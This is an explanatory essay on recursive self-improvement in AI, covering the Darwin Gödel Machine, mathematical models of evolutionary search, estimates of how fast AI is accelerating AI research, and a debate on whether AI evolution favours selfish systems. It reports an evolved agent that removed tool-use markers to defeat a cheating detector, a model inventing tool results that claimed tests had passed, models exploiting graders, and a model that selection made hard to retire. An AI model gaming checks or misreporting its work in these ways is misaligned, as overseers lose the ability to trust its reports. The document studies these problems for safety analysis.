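The third row provides the best evidence of recursion, because the improved agents in that version never do the improving. Letting them do it added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. However, the full run on SWE-bench also cost more, at about $22,000 over two weeks, compared with about $10,000 for the versions in the last two rows. The Polyglot gain is only five tasks out of 50. The best agent scored 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot test, well below its 38 per cent on the tasks used to select it. Such a drop is expected when a search picks the best of many candidates on a small test.

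The archive mattered because progress was uneven. Only 51 per cent of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The changes were ordinary engineering. The best agent could replace a single passage instead of rewriting a whole file, and it tried again if its first attempt had altered only the tests. The best open-source agent that people had built around the same model reached 51 per cent on the same 200 tasks, and the evolved agent scored about the same. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original code. But the code that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added little more than one point when Zhang and colleagues ran it with two Claude models, so some of the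 gains depended on the model.

### What the systems can change

Zhang and colleagues left the archive and the choice of parents outside the agents' control, because evolving those too could have taken far more computing. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that can change more of its own search. Its agent receives a codebase and a measure of performance, edits the code repeatedly within a fixed budget, and returns one solution. An outer loop rewrites the agent and scores each rewrite on a fixed set of tasks from three areas of AI research. A rewrite can change how the agent chooses candidates to work on, selects the solution to return and organises its memory. Each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next step edits. Because the budget is fixed, a higher score means more research for the same money.

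| System | What it changes | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program for the user's problem | Model weights, search rules, evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including prompts and tools | Model weights, archive, choice of parents, coding tests |
| AI research agents (2026) | The agent's own code, including how it searches and remembers | Budget, and the research tasks that decide which rewrites survive |

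Hyperagents evolve an agent that does tasks and a second agent that improves the first. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that TTT-discover changes the model's weights while the model works on a problem. Some models grade their own training, but the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that they learn to exploit the grader.

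### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to compare the speed of such searches with that of natural selection. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, A with probability p and B otherwise. The members of a lineage choose A with probability f. Those who choose the successful action leave m offspring each, and the others leave none. A large lineage therefore grows by a factor of mf when A succeeds and m(1 − f) when B does, and the expected logarithm of its growth is

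log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is largest when f = p. (A lineage that always chose A would die out the first time A failed.) *Growth regret* is the growth that a lineage loses by choosing differently:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use it to measure how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Suppose the environment changes so that p rises from 0.40 to 0.60, while the lineage's f stays at 0.40. Then R = 0.6 log 1.5 + 0.4 log(2/3), or 0.081. A lineage with f = 0.60 typically grows about 8 per cent more in each generation than this one.

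Lo and Zhao start with a population in which one individual in 10,000 has f = 0.60 and the rest have 0.40. In Darwinian evolution no individual changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage outgrows the common one. At an advantage of 0.081 per generation, the rare lineage takes about log(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations, to become as large as the common one.

In *Lamarckian* evolution, named after the biologist who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire in life, the common lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap to the best behaviour and passes the result on. With λ = 0.1, f rises from 0.40 to 0.42 in one generation and to 0.438 in the next.

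In *agent-directed* evolution, the common lineage first makes n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, from zero up to a maximum of ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. With ρ = 0.5, Lo and Zhao's simulations give these average times, in generations.

| Regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
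|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

In the long run, regret shrinks as e^(−κt), where t is the number of generations. The rate κ is 2Δ for Darwinian evolution, where Δ is the initial regret of the common lineage, and −2 log(1 − λ) for Lamarckian evolution. Searching adds to the Lamarckian rate, so agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian. But Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian only if λ exceeds a threshold of 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 7.8 per cent here. Slow learning can reduce regret more slowly than no learning because it makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection between them.

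This condition matters less when good behaviour is rare at the start. With λ = 0.05, which fails the condition, learning still cuts regret to 1 per cent in about 45 generations, while selection alone takes 145. Selection alone would overtake learning only after about 300 generations, when both have almost no regret left. With λ = 0.01, learning takes 223 generations to reach 1 per cent, which is slower than selection alone.

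### What more variants add

The benefit of making more variants depends on how far a single variant can go. If ρ = 1, one lucky variant can close almost the whole gap. Each variant then reduces the logarithm of the gap by an amount that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the best of n such draws averages

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or roughly log n. Regret is nearly proportional to the square of the gap, so the search adds about 2 log n to κ. The gain never stops growing, but it grows slowly. The sum is 5.2 for 100 variants and 9.8 for 10,000, so a hundred times as much search less than doubles the gain.

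On a harder problem, where ρ is below 1, even the best variant leaves part of the gap open, so the gain in κ cannot exceed −2 log(1 − ρ). This limit is 1.39 for ρ = 0.5, where a single variant already provides 0.61, and 0.21 for ρ = 0.1.

If each variant costs a twentieth as much as a round of learning and λ = 0.1, the cheapest plan is to make nine variants per generation at ρ = 1, three at ρ = 0.2 and none at ρ = 0.005. An agent should therefore search less on harder problems if it wants to save money, but make as many variants as it can test at once if it wants speed regardless of cost. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which used roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

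### Searching for the wrong thing

All these speeds are for an evaluator with the right target. Lo and Zhao also study an evaluator with the wrong one. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.60 but the evaluator rewards closeness to 0.70. The lineage starts at 0.40, improves until about 0.60, and then gets worse as it continues towards 0.70, where its true regret is 0.023. Its measured performance improves the whole way, and more variants only bring it to 0.70 sooner.

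The population can still recover, because reproduction in the model depends on real results, not on the evaluator's judgment. The rare lineage at 0.60 eventually outgrows the one at 0.70, but its advantage is so small that it needs about 400 generations to catch up. Smaller errors do less harm per generation but last much longer. If the evaluator's target were 0.65, the lineage at 0.60 would need about 1,700 generations to catch up.

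An experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine gave the highest score to an agent that cheated. When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool, such as a report that tests had passed when it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues set their system to evolve agents that did this less. Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote into the record whenever it used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. Another scored 1.67 without cheating, but a developer who trusted the score would have picked the agent that removed the markers.

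The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and cheating was more common when the code was visible. They caught this case by reading the changes. The loop could not have corrected it, because the same score measured progress and helped choose the next parents. In Lo and Zhao's model, real results provide that correction.

Lo and Zhao's model makes search look safer and steadier than it is. In the model, every variant moves towards the target, whereas nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents lost the ability to edit code. The model's evaluator always identifies the best variant, but real coding tests give noisy scores. Because λ, ρ and n stay the same in every generation, the agent gets better at its task but never at improving itself, so the model leaves out the point of recursive self-improvement. The term "agent-directed" also fits today's systems only partly,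 because the model's agent chooses how many variants to make, whereas Zhang and colleagues fixed that number for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### A tree of programs

Harris drops the assumption that successors are better. The model is an infinite tree of programs, in which each program branches to the successors it might design. Program m proposes successor n with probability Q(n, m), which depends only on how m works. Program m's fitness, f(m), is the amount of computing people decide to give its successors. If y(m) is the amount of program m in one generation, the amount of n in the next is the sum over m of Q(n, m)·f(m)·y(m).

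A DNA mutation is small, and a later mutation can reverse it, so biologists can often model evolution as movement over a fixed fitness landscape until selection and mutation balance. A program that redesigns itself may share little with its parent and will practically never return to an earlier design, so it does not reach such a balance.

Fitness can fall forever in this model, for example if each program designs exactly one successor that is half as fit as itself. Only one kind of program exists at a time, so there is no variation for selection to act on, and the decline comes entirely from the transmission term of the Price equation. People can refuse to fund bad successors, but they can only choose among the successors that have been designed.

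The fittest program may lose to a less fit one whose descendants are fitter. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, A's lineage has sizes 4, 4, 4, 4 over the next four generations, and B's has sizes 1, 2, 4, 8. The *lineage exponent* measures a lineage's average growth factor per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. When one of two competing lineages has the larger exponent, its share of the population approaches 100 per cent.

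A program's exponent is always at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their growth counts as part of its own. A developer cannot calculate the exponent in advance, since it depends on designs that do not exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a rough substitute. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants.

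### When fitness must rise

Harris proves that fitness does rise under a condition called *η-locking*. Every program must have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes further copies. The proof also requires an upper limit on the fitness that any program can reach, and average fitness then converges to that limit.

If the limit is 2 and η is 0.1, a locked program with a fitness of 2 doubles every generation. Unlocked programs can grow at most 1.8-fold, because at least a tenth of their successors are locked. The best locked copies therefore take over, and a bad redesign can no longer destroy what an earlier program achieved. Eventually almost the whole population consists of programs that have stopped changing. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine also protects against bad redesigns, by keeping old agents available as parents.

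A weaker condition, *η-preservation*, requires only that each program produce a successor at least as fit as itself with probability at least η. This guarantees a long-run growth factor of at least η times the limit, or 0.2 in the example, but fitness can keep rising and falling. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not get rid of bad programs. A new design can be so fit that it swamps all the older copies, while most of its successors are useless. The same can happen with the next great design.

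### Selection for ability and deception

Harris next supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deception. Deception here means anything that improves an evaluator's opinion of the program without making it more useful. Successors inherit the two parts independently. With locking and limited fitness, both parts rise to their maximum.

If ability can contribute up to 5 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 3, the fittest possible program has the most of both and scores 8. An honest program of the highest ability scores 5 and loses to an equally able one that also deceives. This happens as long as deception adds to the score, even if the evaluators value ability and do not want deception.

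The result depends on a program being able to become more deceptive without losing ability. If there were a trade-off, selection would favour whichever mixture of the two scored highest, which could be complete honesty if evaluators were hard to fool. But the two traits could also reinforce each other, since a more capable program may be better at finding an evaluator's weak points.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective, automatic tests instead of human judgement. Programs would then no longer gain an advantage by deceiving people, but they could still gain one by exploiting the test, as when the agent that deleted the markers defeated an automatic detector. High average fitness also gives little assurance of safety if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because a few bad programs can remain even as the average approaches its maximum.

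Real systems violate several of Harris's other assumptions. Each program in the tree has exactly one parent, so no successor can combine the work of two lineages. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that explores many modifications, inspects the code and merges those that are compatible, without using task scores to decide what to keep. This avoids fitting the agent to one benchmark, but selection now depends on a judgement of compatibility, which can also be wrong. Harris's programs also do not communicate, whereas the agents that OpenAI set to work on Navier–Stokes shared intermediate findings. Finally, Harris's programs cannot adjust their designs in response to rivals or evaluators, so the model covers deception that arises by chance and spreads through selection, but not an AI system that studies its evaluators and plans how to mislead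 them.

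## How much AI research done by AI speeds up progress

AI developers now use AI throughout their routine research, though few AI systems rewrite their own code. Agents write code, run experiments and monitor training runs, while people choose the goals and judge the results. If this makes models improve faster, developers will have better agents sooner, which could speed up research further. The effect could also fade, because much of the gain at one stage of research may not carry over to the next.

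### From faster coding to faster progress

AI can make a single task faster, let a researcher get more done overall (*researcher uplift*), or make models' capabilities grow faster. Reports on AI research often quote a figure for one of these effects as if it described another.

Suppose a researcher spends five days coding an experiment and another five planning it, waiting for it to run and interpreting the results. If an agent makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days instead of ten, so the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects in the same period. Even instant coding would only double the number, because the other five days would remain.

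More of the gain is lost because better algorithms are only one source of progress in AI models. On the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give, effective compute grows 3.75-fold a year from hardware and spending and threefold from better algorithms. If algorithms improved 1.8 times as fast and hardware kept its old pace, effective compute would grow about 28-fold a year instead of 11-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.4 times as fast. In this example, a tenfold speedup in coding makes progress only 40 per cent faster, and only if researchers also get enough chips for the extra experiments. But the example may understate the gain, because faster coding lets people try ideas that they would otherwise have skipped.

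Figures for code output need a large discount as a measure of productivity. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Research tasks and research judgement

OpenAI estimated in the November part of *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks without help in March and 46 per cent in October, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs trained models.

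A higher success rate matters more when tasks depend on each other. If a project has four consecutive tasks and failures are independent, an agent with a 23 per cent success rate on each task finishes the whole project unaided about 3 times in 1,000. At 46 per cent, it does so about 45 times in 1,000, or 16 times as often. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. In the September part of the same series, OpenAI said that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so the October tasks may have been harder than those in March. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its counts of code and experiments.

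These success rates do not measure how well agents choose which experiments to run, which is a different skill from carrying them out. In September, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system. If agents deliver results faster than people can judge them, those decisions will limit the pace of progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

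The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

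Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many tests into one score.

| What METR estimated | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
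| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The main interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere in the second row's range, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later pace look more impressive.

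The newer internal models make a lasting change in the rate of capability growth more plausible, because they do not fit a pattern of one jump followed by a return to the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for that pattern, with Claude Mythos as the jump, from public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

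Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason to withhold a training method, but a less convincing one to withhold a growth rate. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

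Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold, so it matters whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above 2. In August the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

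### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

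√(labour × experimental compute).

Tripling that pace without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra puts the initial uplift in labour at between four and nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times, or ten days' work per researcher per day. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

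Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and in an earlier review it criticised Anthropic's survey of model use for its small sample and framing. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The trial involved older models and less practised users, but it is still a reason not to give much weight to the agreement between the estimates of 10 and 12.

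A tenfold uplift is also hard to reconcile with the coding example. If even a fifth of a researcher's work still went at its old speed, the uplift could not exceed five. Either AI already speeds up nearly everything Anthropic's researchers do, or Cotra's calculation overstates how much labour is needed. The result depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, tripling the pace would take a 4.8-fold uplift instead of a ninefold one.

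### The returns parameter

To find out whether the loop can sustain itself, economists use a formula for how research builds on earlier research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β),

where A is the level of AI software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

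If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips do more research, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is less than β. The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

If λ = 1 and the first doubling of software takes 12 months, the formula gives these times for the first five doublings.

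| r | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.07 | 12, 11.5, 11, 10.5, 10 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |

At r = 2, the doublings speed up so much that software would become infinitely good after about 41 months, so something outside the formula would have to stop the growth before then. At r = 1.07, that point is more than 20 years away. Values of r slightly above and slightly below 1 give almost the same results for years, though discussions of r tend to treat 1 as a sharp threshold. A sudden takeoff needs an r well above 1, or a first doubling that takes far less than a year.

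Because AI does not yet do all the research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of AI on research to the effect of past ideas to assess whether progress would speed up with no growth in human labour or chips. In the paper's rough calibration, it would if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain required. The combined effect was therefore still too weak in September 2026, though the paper cites signs that it is getting stronger. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

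### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli replaces the single returns parameter with two. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can handle, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest of the research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers must cover more tasks. A software-driven intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

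The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and measures effort by the size of laboratories' staff, which grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the natural logarithms of these growth factors gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

The capability returns are

k·s·g / ((1 − σ)·0.86).

Here g is the growth rate of the time horizon, which is the length of task that models complete half the time. The value of g is 1.93 a year in natural logarithms, and the share of that growth due to software, s, is 0.46. The number k describes how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The number σ, which measures how easily one research task can stand in for another,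 is 0.61. Together these values give about 3.5.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Capability returns and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of draws. In another 37 per cent, only capability returns did, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges are judgements.

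Whether an explosion occurs depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. The estimates of training efficiency covered earlier differ just as much. In the same fraction, Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold annual gain gives returns of 0.86, while Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain gives 2.1. Both gains are in the efficiency of training AI models, whereas the fraction calls for the efficiency of running them. Other researchers' central estimates of r range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

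The capability figure is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on the assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. OpenAI's success rates range from 25 to 79 per cent depending on the kind of work, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard.

### Whether experiments run short of chips

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments use. An AI system can produce ten times as many ideas without there being ten times as many chips to test them on. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and compute, which measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If the two start out equally important and compute stays fixed, research output rises as follows.

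| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops the loop, however good the AI researchers become. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, compute and labour substitute for each other well, while in the other, research needs them in nearly fixed proportions. The data may be too limited to settle the question, because they cover only four companies over ten years, in which staff and chips mostly grew together.

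One reply is that AI can get more research out of the same chips. A model that needed half as many experiments as people do to reach the same finding would in effect double the laboratory's experimental compute, and more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps less if the experiments that matter have to be nearly as large as the final training run. Small trials have a poor record of predicting which optimisers work at scale, which suggests that some experiments do have to be that large. Laboratories know how long their researchers wait for chips and how many good ideas go untested. METR saw evidence on such bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the details are redacted.

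A related objection is that ideas get harder to find. Developers can make some improvements only once, such as removing duplicated text from their training data or correcting the balance between model size and data. But r already accounts for this through β, so the objection counts against an estimate of r above 1 only if ideas are about to get harder to find at a faster rate than in the period the estimate is based on.

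### Gains that come from scale

Estimates of r may also be too high because some algorithms, such as the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger models. Part of the apparent improvement in software therefore comes from the growth of training runs, and that part would be missing in an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should train the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations and estimate how many the 2025 algorithms would need to match the result. If they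 would need 2.5 × 10^25, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

The logarithm of the corrected gain is 24 per cent smaller. This difference is modest compared with the other uncertainties, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91. Davidson's better argument is that companies probably measure their progress every few months. The measured gain from an algorithm found in January would then include the growth in compute up to April, but not the growth over the rest of the year. If the improvements in the example arrived evenly and the company measured them every quarter, it would record about a 2.7-fold gain and overstate r by only 8 per cent.

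This defence applies to figures that companies calculate for themselves, but not to an r based on a decade of published models, because that estimate credits the transformer with the effects of years of growth in compute after its invention.

### Why progress can look steady from outside

In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but saw no sign of runaway acceleration. On this view, developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, to keep up their pace.

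METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens the claim that nothing has sped up, at least at Anthropic. Outsiders also see the strongest models late or not at all. The figure for all developers, 1.4, is closer to what Naam described, but METR offers two possible explanations for why it differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

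Progress can stay steady even when AI contributes a lot to research. Suppose each year's advance takes twice as much research labour as the last, while hiring increases the workforce by only 50 per cent a year. AI then has to raise researchers' output by another third every year to keep progress steady, so it does a growing part of the work without any visible acceleration. This fits Naam's point about needing better AI to maintain the pace. If all the gains from AI go into offsetting harder problems, the feedback loop does not produce runaway progress.

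The size of Naam's gap is harder to defend. Naam charts the loop's strength using a model by Cunningham and colleagues, and their calibration of it falls short by a factor of about 1.7 (15 per cent against 9). Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence of a weaker loop, but also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and calls for better data. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they most want companies to publish, including how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how research spending divides between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Davidson wants companies to report how new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale. Companies could release most of these figures without describing their algorithms.

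## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve by themselves

As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, people could lose control over which systems get copied. Researchers disagree about whether this would produce selfish AI. In this debate, a selfish system is one that preserves and spreads itself at others' expense, whether or not it means to.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would produce such systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out and dispute his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. The argument runs roughly as follows.

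1. Companies and governments compete by building many different AI systems, and they copy features of the successful ones and drop the rest.
2. This meets Lewontin's three conditions, so AI systems undergo natural selection.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits. It favours altruism only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can return a favour.
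4. AI systems far more capable than people would not be our relatives and would not need our favours.
5. The systems that spread will therefore tend to deceive people and seek power.

A company that gives its AI more freedom and weaker moral constraints may outcompete a more careful rival. If so, the rival's good intentions have little effect on which systems spread.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept the second step but argue that the meaning of "natural selection" changes before the third. Lewontin's three conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so a dog breeder who lets only the gentlest puppies have offspring meets them all. The tendency towards selfishness comes from *blind* selection, where nobody picks the parents and organisms leave more offspring by surviving and taking resources. When people pick the parents, the result depends on what they want. Many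 dog breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, but people bred some fighting dogs to be vicious.

On this account, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Current AI easily meets this definition, because people decide which models to train, release and retire. Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since an army that selected weapons for lethality would be breeding them just as much as a company that selects chatbots for politeness.

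The philosophers also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Animals inherit from one or two parents and mostly vary in small, undirected ways, but AI developers borrow ideas from rival companies and make large changes on purpose, so the evolution of AI is less Darwinian. This point is weaker than the one about breeders, because if developers reward the wrong trait, skilled engineering produces that trait sooner too.

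Market competition need not reduce safety either. Flying and nuclear power became safer under competition, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The airline Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness in particular. The comparison works better for accidents that hurt the customer or the company than for harm to outsiders.

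An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives. The philosophers reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the argument is circular. But a trait can fool a selector without any motive behind it. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that defeated its detector was not selfish, yet the people controlling the experiment still got a result they did not want.

### Breeders and ecosystems

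The dispute moved to the journal *PNAS* in 2026, when two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published *Evolvable AI*. The paper warns about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes a *breeder* scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Its examples of the second include Tierra, a sealed digital world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, followed by others that exploited those parasites.

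They think that current techniques are edging towards an ecosystem, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely decided which of the system's agents reproduced. Boudry is right, and the people running the experiment could also have stopped it at any time.

Two of their objections to the domestication argument are harder to dismiss. The first is that animal breeders mostly select traits, such as coat colour or the taste of milk, that do not affect how easily people can control the animal. AI developers select for intelligence, which is the advantage that lets people control animals. Successfully breeding AI systems would therefore gradually remove the developers' control over them.

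The second objection is that no single breeder exists. Anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights, and hobbyists, platforms and criminals all select for different things. A company may select for docility, and a later user for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan, and dog breeds diverged because owners wanted different things. When a criminal selects an AI for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, not from blind evolution. Varied aims should also make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type.

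This settles what to call the process, but it does not show that anyone controls the outcome. Breeders with different aims can all promote the same unintended trait. Probably few of the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o wanted a model that was hard to retire, but the traits they liked made it so. If many kinds of users become attached to or dependent on their models, models that are hard to withdraw will spread even though nobody selected them for that.

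Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make further points in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), which responds to a shorter version of Boudry's criticism. They argue that evaluators can judge only the outward behaviour of a complex AI and may miss rare catastrophic failures, and that deception gives an AI leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to reproduce. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They call for precautions before the danger is certain, because experts disagree and the worst outcome is the collapse of society.

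In a further reply in *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a rare fault is more serious in an AI model than in an animal. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. A breeder can tolerate one bad dog in a million, but every copy of a model has the same fault, and together the copies may handle millions of requests a day.

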